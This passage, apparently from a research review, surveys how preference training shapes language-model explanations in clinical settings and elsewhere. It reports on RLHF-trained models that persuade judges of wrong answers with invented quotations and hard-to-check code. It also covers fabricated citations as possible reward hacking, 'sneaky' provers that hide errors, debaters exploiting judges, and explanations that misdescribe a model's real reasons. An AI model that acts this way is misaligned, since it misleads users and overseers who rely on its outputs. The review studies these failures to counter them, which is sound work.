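A panel of specialists in reproductive medicine reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each text. They rated the SFT and GRPO outputs, then picked the best text from those two and a third based on the recorded decision. They picked the SFT output 51.2% of the time, the GRPO output 26.2% and the text based on the recorded decision 22.7%. They did not review any DPO outputs, so the study has no human judgment of how DPO changed the model's explanations.

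The ratings were much closer than the picks suggest.

| Doctors' judgment | SFT | GRPO | Adjusted p-value | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| Feasibility of the treatment plan (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 3.99 | Not significant | – |
| Invented or irrelevant content | 18.6% | 15.0% | – | – |

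The team corrected for testing several ratings, and both significant results have p-values just below the usual threshold of 0.05. An effect size of 0.22 is small, with the average gap between the two models about a fifth of the gap's typical variation from case to case. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the SFT model's reasoning would be rated higher in about 59% of cases. This roughly fits the doctors' choices, as they picked SFT 66% of the time when they picked one of the two models.

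Liu and colleagues call it an alignment paradox that better accuracy came with worse judgments from doctors. They argue that GRPO rewards only the final decisions, so the reasoning can drift from the steps doctors expect, while the SFT model keeps imitating an expert's reasoning. The ratings for reasoning support this. But the SFT model learned its reasoning from text written by another language model working from doctors' examples, so any style the doctors liked came from experts only indirectly. The largest effect was also in the feasibility of the plan, which concerns the decisions themselves. Because the two models matched the record almost equally often, the study provides little evidence that accuracy and doctors' approval trade off. It provides better evidence that doctors can prefer one model's explanations to another's when the two models are similarly accurate.

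The doctors may instead have responded to presentation. They found less invented or irrelevant content in GRPO's outputs and still preferred the other model's. But the difference is only 3.6 percentage points, and the doctors may have thought most of this content did no harm. Liu and colleagues neither reported nor adjusted for the outputs' length or formatting, so their data can't show whether presentation influenced the doctors.

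*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives mixed evidence about how presentation relates to clinicians' choices. It collected 1,571 choices from 357 clinicians, who each asked their own questions and compared answers from two randomly selected models. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. In an analysis of several features together, bold text and lists still predicted the choices, but length did not. Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 choices, of which about a third concerned depth and detail and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

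Wu and colleagues also found that adjusting for style hardly changed the overall ranking of the 12 models (correlation 0.96), although the leading model dropped to third place. This is more reassuring for comparing which models clinicians prefer than for training, because a ranking averages over many choices, while a reward model or DPO learns from each pair. If all the models use bold text about equally often, a preference for bold text will cancel out of the ranking but still affect which answer in each pair counts as better.

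#### The record as a disputed reference

The third possibility is that matching the record is a weak standard. Liu and colleagues' physicians said that the choice of regimen varies with the doctor's preference, the patient's hormonal response and earlier treatment, and that several regimens can be valid for the same patient. GRPO's reward gives no credit for a valid alternative to the recorded regimen. All the records also come from one hospital, so a model that matches them has learned that hospital's habits along with its medical knowledge.

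Other studies confirm that competent doctors often decide differently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose an action in each of 50 cases. Pairs of physicians chose the same action in 38% to 82% of cases, and overall agreement corrected for chance was only 0.244. The cases test doctors' values, so doctors probably disagree about them more than about everyday cases.

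Even a calculation may lack a single right answer. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians who rechecked a set of clinical scores noticed that many notes covered weeks or months of illness, but the question didn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Converting a methadone dose into its morphine equivalent also gave different results depending on which guideline the physician used.

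The weakness of the record could explain why the recorded decision came last in the infertility study. It explains the preference for SFT over GRPO less well, because both models learned from the same records. The recorded decision's low score is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether that text included any reasoning. If it didn't, doctors may have passed over it because it gave no reasons. If it did, a language model had presumably written that reasoning too. Either way, the 22.7% does not show that the models made better decisions than the doctors, and the study did not compare the plans with what happened to the patients.

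More than one of these explanations could be true, but a further experiment could help separate them. Doctors could first judge each plan without its reasoning. Then they could judge the SFT model's plan with reasoning in the GRPO model's style, and the GRPO model's plan with reasoning in the SFT model's style. If they preferred the same plan regardless of style, the record would be the more likely problem. If they preferred the same style regardless of plan, the explanation would be driving their preference, and someone would still have to check whether its steps were sound or merely plausible.

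#### A case where training on references won doctors over

Doctors can still approve of a model trained with a reward for matching reference answers. Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*, trained a model to interpret chest X-rays. The final training stage used GRPO with a reward based mainly on agreement with the reference answer. Four specialists, working in two groups, compared the model's reasoning on 210 items with that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model.

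| Specialists' judgment | Trained model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that correctly describe the X-ray | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning complete enough to reach the answer | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Preferred overall | 74.2% | 25.8% |

The specialists preferred the trained model about three to one, although its steps were correct no more often. The preference may be partly due to completeness, since an explanation that leaves out a necessary step gives less support for its answer. But the reward also included a small bonus for giving the coordinates of image regions, as long as they fell within the image. Referring to specific regions can make reasoning look careful even when the description of the region is wrong.

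The two groups made the same overall choice about 71% of the time. Given how often each group preferred the trained model, chance agreement would be about 62%, so kappa is roughly 0.24. A developer who trained on one group's choices would be using many labels that the other group would have reversed. The study doesn't directly contradict the infertility result, because Zhu and colleagues compared their model with one that had no special training on X-rays, while Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with the SFT model it started from.

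### Clinicians choose among five assessments

Unlike these two teams, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model on clinicians' choices. Their paper, *MentalHospital*, describes a simulated psychiatric clinic, built from 1,193 patient records, in which language models play the doctor. To score the models' work, the team trained five evaluators, together called MentalEval, which cover empathy, interviewing, clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and treatment plans. Each evaluator writes a rationale and ends with a score from 1 to 5. The rationale is the text to be judged, and like CriticGPT's critiques of code, it explains what is right or wrong with someone else's work.

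To produce the training material, five large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each assessed the same piece of work against a rubric. They were instructed to quote evidence and to give no credit for length, fluency or medical vocabulary. When enough of them agreed on a score, the assessments that gave that score became examples for SFT. Otherwise, a clinician read the work and all five assessments, and picked the one whose score and rationale fitted best. This reserves clinicians' time for disagreements, where a human decision is most useful.

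Yang and colleagues then turned each pick into preference pairs. Every assessment with the same score as the clinician's pick counted as chosen, and every one with a different score counted as rejected. In an invented example, a depressed patient has had a manic episode before. The plan being assessed is an antidepressant alone, which can set off another manic episode.

| Assessment | Score | Rationale | Status in training |
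|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the clinician's pick) | 2 | The plan ignores the earlier manic episode, which makes an antidepressant alone risky. | Chosen |
| 2 | 2 | The plan omits a brain scan, which every depressed patient needs. | Chosen |
| 3 | 3 | An antidepressant alone could trigger mania, but the plan does treat the depression. | Rejected |
| 4 | 4 | The plan is a standard treatment for depression and suits this patient. | Rejected |
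| 5 | 1 | The patient is not depressed and needs no treatment. | Rejected |

The clinician picked assessment 1 over each of the other four. The rule keeps three of these comparisons but drops the one between assessments 1 and 2, the only one in which the scores were equal and the rationale alone made the difference. If the team uses every combination, the rule also adds three comparisons the clinician never made, ranking assessment 2 above assessments 3, 4 and 5. One of these ranks a false claim about brain scans above a correct warning about mania.

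The rule makes sense if the score matters most, because each pick produces more pairs and all of them favour the score that the clinician endorsed. It is weaker for improving rationales because, as with pairs of explanations that defend different answers, the model can learn which score fits without learning which reasons are good. Keeping the dropped comparison would have required no extra work from the clinician, who had already made it.

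The clinician is also limited to the assessments the five models produce. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), eight models scored responses on five clinical tasks, and no model agreed with physicians on all five tasks as well as the physicians agreed with each other. If all five assessments in a set miss the same flaw in a treatment plan, the clinician can only pick the best of the incomplete rationales, and DPO will still train the model to imitate it.

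#### Better scores, untested rationales

Yang and colleagues collected 3,823 preference pairs and tested the evaluators on work from 40 new cases. They compared each evaluator's score with one that three experts had given independently.

| Average of the five evaluators | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score as the experts | 36.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.759 | 0.879 | 0.944 |
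| Average error, in points | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The weighted kappa penalises large errors much more than small ones. The reported percentages fit a test of 40 items per evaluator, so DPO raised the number of matching scores from about 128 to 158 out of 200. After DPO, the average error equals the share of wrong scores, so every remaining error was a single point. Training on the clinicians' picks evidently helped the evaluators score like experts. The improvement was largest for empathy and interviewing, where agreement after SFT had been lowest. But the team did not try further SFT on the assessments that clinicians had picked, so part of the gain might come from the extra expert data rather than the preference pairs.

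The test also left out disputed cases, because the team kept only items on which all three experts gave the same score. Doctors disagree often enough for this to matter. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in a large collection of graded medical conversations. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, and any two of them agreed 84.1% of the time on average. At that rate, keeping only items on which three physicians agree would remove between 16% and 24% of the items. A five-point score leaves more room for disagreement than a judgment of correctness, so MentalEval's filter may have removed more. The test therefore measures the evaluators only on items where three experts agreed, although they were trained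 on cases where five models disagreed.

The test also doesn't cover the rationales, because the team compared only the evaluators' scores with the experts'. An evaluator that gave the invented treatment plan a 2 because of the missing brain scan would pass. DeepSeek's proof checker had the same problem until mathematicians judged its analyses too. Yang and colleagues had already asked clinicians to consider the rationale when making their picks, so they could have asked the same experts whether the trained evaluators' reasons were true and supported the score.

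The evaluators' scores for diagnostic reasoning show why this would be useful. When psychiatrists and psychologists took the doctor's role in the simulation, they scored 83.2% for identifying and ranking the patient's recorded disorders, and MentalEval gave their diagnostic reasoning an average of 2.54 out of 5. The model QwQ-32B scored only 26.4% on the disorders but received 3.14 for its reasoning, the highest of any participant. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that models and clinicians have complementary strengths. The rubric rewards an argument that applies the diagnostic criteria step by step, which clinicians may not bother to write out, and by design it doesn't score whether the diagnosis is correct. A model trained to score well with this evaluator could learn to argue more thoroughly for the wrong disorder.

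## Arguments trained to win human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF can teach models to persuade people of wrong answers. The researchers trained small models from 2023 and 2024, then compared how often people accepted the outputs with how often the outputs were right.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a right answer or a working program.
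- Human approval is whether a person with limited time judges the output to be correct.
- The training proxy is an automatic stand-in for human approval, usually a reward model, because asking a person about every text written during training would cost too much.

RLHF raises only the proxy. If the proxy shares people's weaknesses, approval can rise with it while correctness stays the same.

| | Reading questions | Programming |
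|---|---|---|
| Output | One of two answers, with an argument for it | A Python program |
| Material | A story or article of about 5,000 tokens | A problem description |
| Correct if | It matches the answer chosen by people with no time limit | It passes every official test (34 on average) |
| Training proxy | One of two reward models | The two simplest official tests |
| Judges | 35 experienced readers, including teachers and editors | 10 engineering and computer science students |
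| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

For the reading questions, the "task-specific" reward model was trained on people's verdicts on single answers and arguments, and the "general" one on pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team used two simple tests as the proxy instead of a model of human preferences, to imitate the judges in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests. This proxy correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between judges.

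### More approval without more right answers

Each group judged outputs for 250 items without knowing whether they came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

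Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, judges were less accurate than chance after training. They probably also became less willing to accept right answers. If about half the answers were wrong, accepting wrong answers 24 points more often would raise overall approval by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6.0. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the case, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results.

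Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them directly for correct answers. These models answered correctly more often and misled people much less often. But their arguments for answers to the reading questions were generally unconvincing, and judges often chose "unsure". Rewarding only the answer avoids teaching a model to persuade, but these results and those of Villa-Arenas and colleagues suggest that it doesn't teach the model to explain.

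### What the trained arguments did

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the inventions became more convincing. Before training, they were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch than invented quotations, because a judge who looks them up will find them in the text.

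The trained arguments were also more consistent. The earlier model might start by defending answer A and end by defending B, and judges noticed the switch. The trained model kept to one answer, and its mistakes were more often subtle errors about cause and effect. Wen and colleagues illustrate these patterns with examples, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise in approval.

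The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so judges had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's wrong program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it failed the first test the judge wrote.

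Invented evidence also becomes more common in models that other developers have trained. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, which includes SFT and preference training. A scorer that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the cited works existed, rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time because it contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that training for approval is a possible but unproven cause. The study didn't vary the reward, and post-trained models may simply be more likely to comply when asked for sources.

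### The reward model never saw the story

The reading results depend on an unusual training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that each text was cut to about 480 tokens before the model read it. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model usually had to guess. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the text, so they could only favour arguments that sounded right. This is close to a $d$ of zero in the earlier arithmetic of directional errors.

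Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for much of the improvement.

Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking disappeared even without the full text. But they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues' claim holds if approval rises without a matching gain in accuracy. A model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance would fit that claim. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study. Their repaired model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing its arguments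 for those answers are.

Wen and colleagues said the limited information was deliberate, because real judges often can't check a long source. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model but a weaker one of shortening the text for the model being trained, since a developer who wants right answers would let that model read the full source. The reading results are therefore good evidence about RLHF when the model can't find the answer and the judge can't check it, but much weaker evidence about RLHF when both have the information they need.

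This criticism applies less to the programming results, though the study's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Some real annotation resembles the flawed setup. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study usually didn't have to read the source documents in full, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor legal analyses that sound good, whether or not they fit the documents.

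### Would slower experts catch more?

The judges had only three minutes to check an argument against 5,000 tokens of text. The reference answers came from people without a time limit, so readers can evidently do better with more time. An expert with an hour, a search engine and a way to run code might catch most of what the judges missed.

Two of the study's details answer this objection, but only weakly. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. However, they were already close to the ten-minute limit, so this doesn't show how they would have done with an hour. The task-specific reward model learned from judges who had no time limit, but it wasn't given the text they were judging, so it had little chance of learning from their care.

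A better reply is that careful judging is expensive. OpenAI's contractors typically needed most of an hour to write one critique of a program, and few developers could pay for that much time on each of tens of thousands of pairs. Better judges, or judges who know about a planted bug, would help, but training would still reward any persuasive flaw that they regularly missed. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the judges' ability or time, so we don't know how quickly the effect would shrink if either increased.

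### Rewarding explanations that a checker can verify

Another approach is to train models to write explanations that are easier to check. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The next verifier also trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

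People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get right answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model. The helpful prover also solved more problems than it had at the start, but it solved only roughly 60%, compared with roughly 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

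The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. In the game, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, so the verifier could learn to accept a false step like the one in explanation B of the boat item.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work. One model solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. They suspect that the ordinary prover did worse partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations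 easier to check.

Their reward also gives the translator an incentive to make wrong answers persuasive. When the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier less than average receives a fixed penalty of −2. One that convinces it more than average receives a smaller penalty, which grows with how convincing the translation is but reaches only about −1.7 with the four translations they compare at a time. The translator therefore does best by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

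An explanation can also be a program that a computer runs. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, used 120 visual puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from worked examples and applies it to a new case. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93 when it could give just the answer. When it had to write its rule as a program, it solved 68 with the best method. Running the programs on the worked examples did not catch every wrong rule. For 106 puzzles, the researchers obtained a program that reproduced every worked example, but on at least 38 of these the submitted programs failed on the new case.

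### Letting another model object

Few legal or medical explanations can be written as programs, but a second model can argue against them. In a debate, two models defend different answers before a judge. In consultancy, the usual baseline, a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both with people judging claims about COVID-19. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. Consultancy tended to increase the judges' confidence whether or not they were right.

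Results with AI judges are more mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models. In three, debate reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, and in the other two it made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title and notes that models trained to debate can learn to exploit the judge.

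*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded judges most when defending the side the models already favoured, but could write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments for the other side. Annotators asked which argument is better might therefore make different choices from annotators asked which answer is right.

Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge supplied the reward, and the researchers deliberately weakened the judge in one experiment. Letting the first model reply to its critic kept the judge's verdicts more stable. With that reply, training with the weak judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply.

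#### Telling the model how careful the judge is

Developers who can't improve their judges may still know which ones are unreliable. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) included that information in the training prompts, each of which stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Their model checked a user's answers to one-digit addition problems, and the reward often favoured agreeing with a wrong answer. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator could not be swayed at all, a setting not used in training.

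The model then agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. With the descriptions shuffled at random, the rate was 47.6%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop. The method worked in six of nine training runs.

A developer could similarly label each preference pair with the time the annotator took and whether they had the source documents or a reference answer. But judging an explanation is much harder than checking a one-digit sum, and the model would have to infer from less careful choices what a careful expert would prefer.

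## Whether explanations people like describe the model's behaviour

Readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A physics teacher can use explanation A to teach the boat puzzle even if the model had memorised "fall", and a programmer who reads a critique mainly needs to know whether the bug is there. But a clinic might want to know why a model recommended a low dose for one patient. If the model cites her hormone levels but would have recommended the same dose at any level, its explanation may be medically sound and still mislead the clinic about what the model will recommend for the next patient.

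Researchers can test for this kind of error without looking inside the model. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer changed versions of the question. The researchers then ask the model those versions and count the correct predictions. Explanations that lead to correct predictions have high counterfactual simulatability.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, defined two measures of it:

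$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of predictions that match the model's answers}}{\text{number of questions for which the explanation implies an answer}}$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between two of those questions}$$

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would predict "yes" for sparrows, owls, penguins and ostriches, but couldn't predict the answer for bats. If the model answers "no" for penguins and ostriches, only two of the four predictions are correct, so precision is 50%. The model is right about penguins, but its explanation misdescribes how it decides. If it had explained that all eagles can fly, precision would probably be 100%, but the reader could only predict answers about eagles, so generality would be lower.

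Any annotator who knows about penguins would reject "all birds can fly", but an explanation can be imprecise even when it is true. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. An annotator comparing two explanations of the BLT answer would have had no reason to mark this one down.

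### Precision and plausibility in 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. In one, the models answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In the other, they read two replies to an online post and picked the one people had preferred, which is essentially what a reward model does. Language models wrote the changed questions. Crowdworkers made the predictions for the first task and GPT-4 made them for the second.

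Precision was 77% to 84% on the first task and 85% to 93% on the second. Whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because guessing would be right about half the time and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers predict without an explanation.

A check on the method was more informative: when the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Several of the studies described earlier produced explanations in a similar way. Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 defend the reference answer even when it would have chosen another, and Villa-Arenas and colleagues used arguments written for a supplied answer as chosen texts in DPO. Such explanations may teach people about the question, but they describe the model's behaviour poorly.

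Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. For each question they had four explanations, one from each combination of model and method, and checked whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The average rank correlation was 0.02, so plausibility barely predicted precision. The correlation would probably still be weak without noise in the measurements. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38, and even if the precision scores were much noisier, with a reliability of only 0.2, a standard correction for noise would raise the correlation to just 0.08.

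From this correlation, Chen and colleagues infer that RLHF and other methods that optimise for human approval may not make explanations more precise. They did not train a model to test this. The inference is reasonable, since annotators who pick the more plausible of two such explanations would pick the more precise one only about half the time. But training can also change a model in ways that comparing existing explanations would not reveal. It could make the model's answers more consistent, which would raise precision, or teach it to write persuasive explanations that have even less to do with its answers.

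### A positive correlation across models

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found that plausibility and faithfulness increase together. They measured faithfulness with activation patching. They changed a few words of the input so that the correct answer changed, then restored the model's original internal states one at a time to see which mattered most for the original answer. They did the same for the explanation and scored how similar the two patterns were. The score is close to 1 if the answer and the explanation depend on the same states.

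The team applied this to Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes, each as a base model and as a chat model trained from it. The chat models tended to score higher on both faithfulness and plausibility. On one task, the smallest model's faithfulness score was -0.06 as a base model and 0.44 as a chat model.

This is weaker evidence about preference labels than it may seem, because the correlation appears to be across whole models, and there were only six. A more capable model could write explanations that people like more and also score higher on faithfulness, even if, given two explanations from the same model, the one people prefer is no more faithful than the other. Annotators choose between explanations of the same item, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues measured.

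GPT-4o also supplied the plausibility ratings, and one of the six questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not observe. The faithfulness score is also limited, because an explanation can depend on the same internal states as the answer and still describe them falsely. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small.

### Readers become more confident than accurate

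Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the comparison that Chen and colleagues lacked. They had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But people became much more confident, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that increase may come from seeing the questions a second time.

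The participants' written reasons suggest that people did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that didn't affect the model's answer. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

Language models that made the same kind of predictions gained far more from the explanations, about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions people also answered, a model's yes-or-no prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. Explanations that help a model predict another model may therefore not help people. Most of the larger studies use only models as readers.

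*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is one of these. The researchers asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, about cases described by a short list of features. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted the decisions for other real cases that differed from the originals in one or two features. The researchers measured how much seeing the explanation improved accuracy, as a share of the largest improvement possible, which is how Macina and colleagues scored their simulated student's progress. The gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. For the people in Hong and Roth's study, the same calculation gives about 5%.

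Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with a different model's explanation of the same decision. The model's own explanation gave a gain 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than the replacement, which they take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements still gave roughly nine tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from reading a sensible argument for the decision, perhaps because models tend to weigh the same features in similar ways. Annotators can recognise a sensible argument, so their choices might improve this part of simulatability, but they have no obvious way to recognise the part that depends on the model's information about itself.

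For each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men. An annotator who saw only the first case would probably have liked the explanation, because its stated principle is respectable and easy to follow.

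A failed prediction does not always show that an explanation is unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two of their models. Even someone who always predicted the model's most common answer would have reached a gain of only 78% for one and 91% for the other. The explanations produced a gain of about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

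They also examined successive training checkpoints of the model Olmo 3 and reported that faithfulness may increase during post-training. This fits the higher scores of Yeo and colleagues' chat models and counts somewhat against the pessimistic inference from 2023. But post-training mixes several methods, so neither result shows what preference training contributes.

### Training models to explain their own mistakes

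In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of surprising behaviour in models' responses to real users. An AI agent searched for the behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 described a small function, randomNum, and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently misled the model, although its explanation of the code did not indicate this.

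The researchers used SFT to train two models on thousands of such findings, so that each model would explain its own behaviour and cite the edits that would change it. Five other models, from weak to strong, then predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour in new cases. Explanations written before training didn't help any of the predictors. Those written after training helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The strong predictors could already predict well from the conversation alone and did worse when they relied on the explanation, while the weak ones had little accuracy to lose.

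Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A decision about heart disease depends on a few listed features, so an explanation can simply name the important ones. But a mistake in a long conversation could have many causes, and the model may not be able to identify the right one. The training can't explain the difference, since the explanations didn't help before training either.

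The models were trained on explanations derived from experiments rather than on annotators' preferences, yet they still learned the confident, specific style more reliably than the accuracy. If anything, this makes the result more discouraging for preference labels, because choices by annotators who can't check the causes would provide an even weaker training signal for accuracy.

Models did better at the narrower task of predicting, with only a "yes" or "no", whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Training on this task improved their accuracy substantially, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't seen. Training can check a yes-or-no answer against a measured result, but it doesn't test each of the many claims in an explanation.

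### Preference pairs from experiments on the model

Developers can also judge explanations by how well they predict the model's behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. They rewarded written reasoning that let another model predict whether the answer would change without the cue. The model could still defer to the professor, as long as its reasoning made that clear. An annotator might well prefer a careful argument to an admission that the model had followed a professor's opinion.

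The method raised the accuracy of predictions about cues by 35 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of predictions about more general changes to the questions by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't extend to cues against an answer. The method seems to teach a model to report a known kind of influence much better than it teaches the model to explain itself in general.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a model that explains why a reward model scored one text above another. In an invented example, a reward model gives explanation B of the boat puzzle a score of 1.9 and explanation A a score of 1.2. The explainer proposes two features that B has and A lacks as reasons for the difference. A language model then adds each feature to A and removes it from B, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores the new versions.

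| Proposed reason for B's higher score | A with the feature added | B with the feature removed | Status in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| B describes what an observer would see | 1.2 → 1.6 | 1.9 → 1.4 | Chosen |
| B mentions that the bottom carries the stone's weight | 1.2 → 1.1 | 1.9 → 1.8 | Rejected |

A reason counts as successful only if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The successful reasons for a pair of texts form the chosen text for DPO, and an equal number of unsuccessful ones form the rejected text. Both reasons in the table sound sensible, and a person choosing between them might well pick the second.

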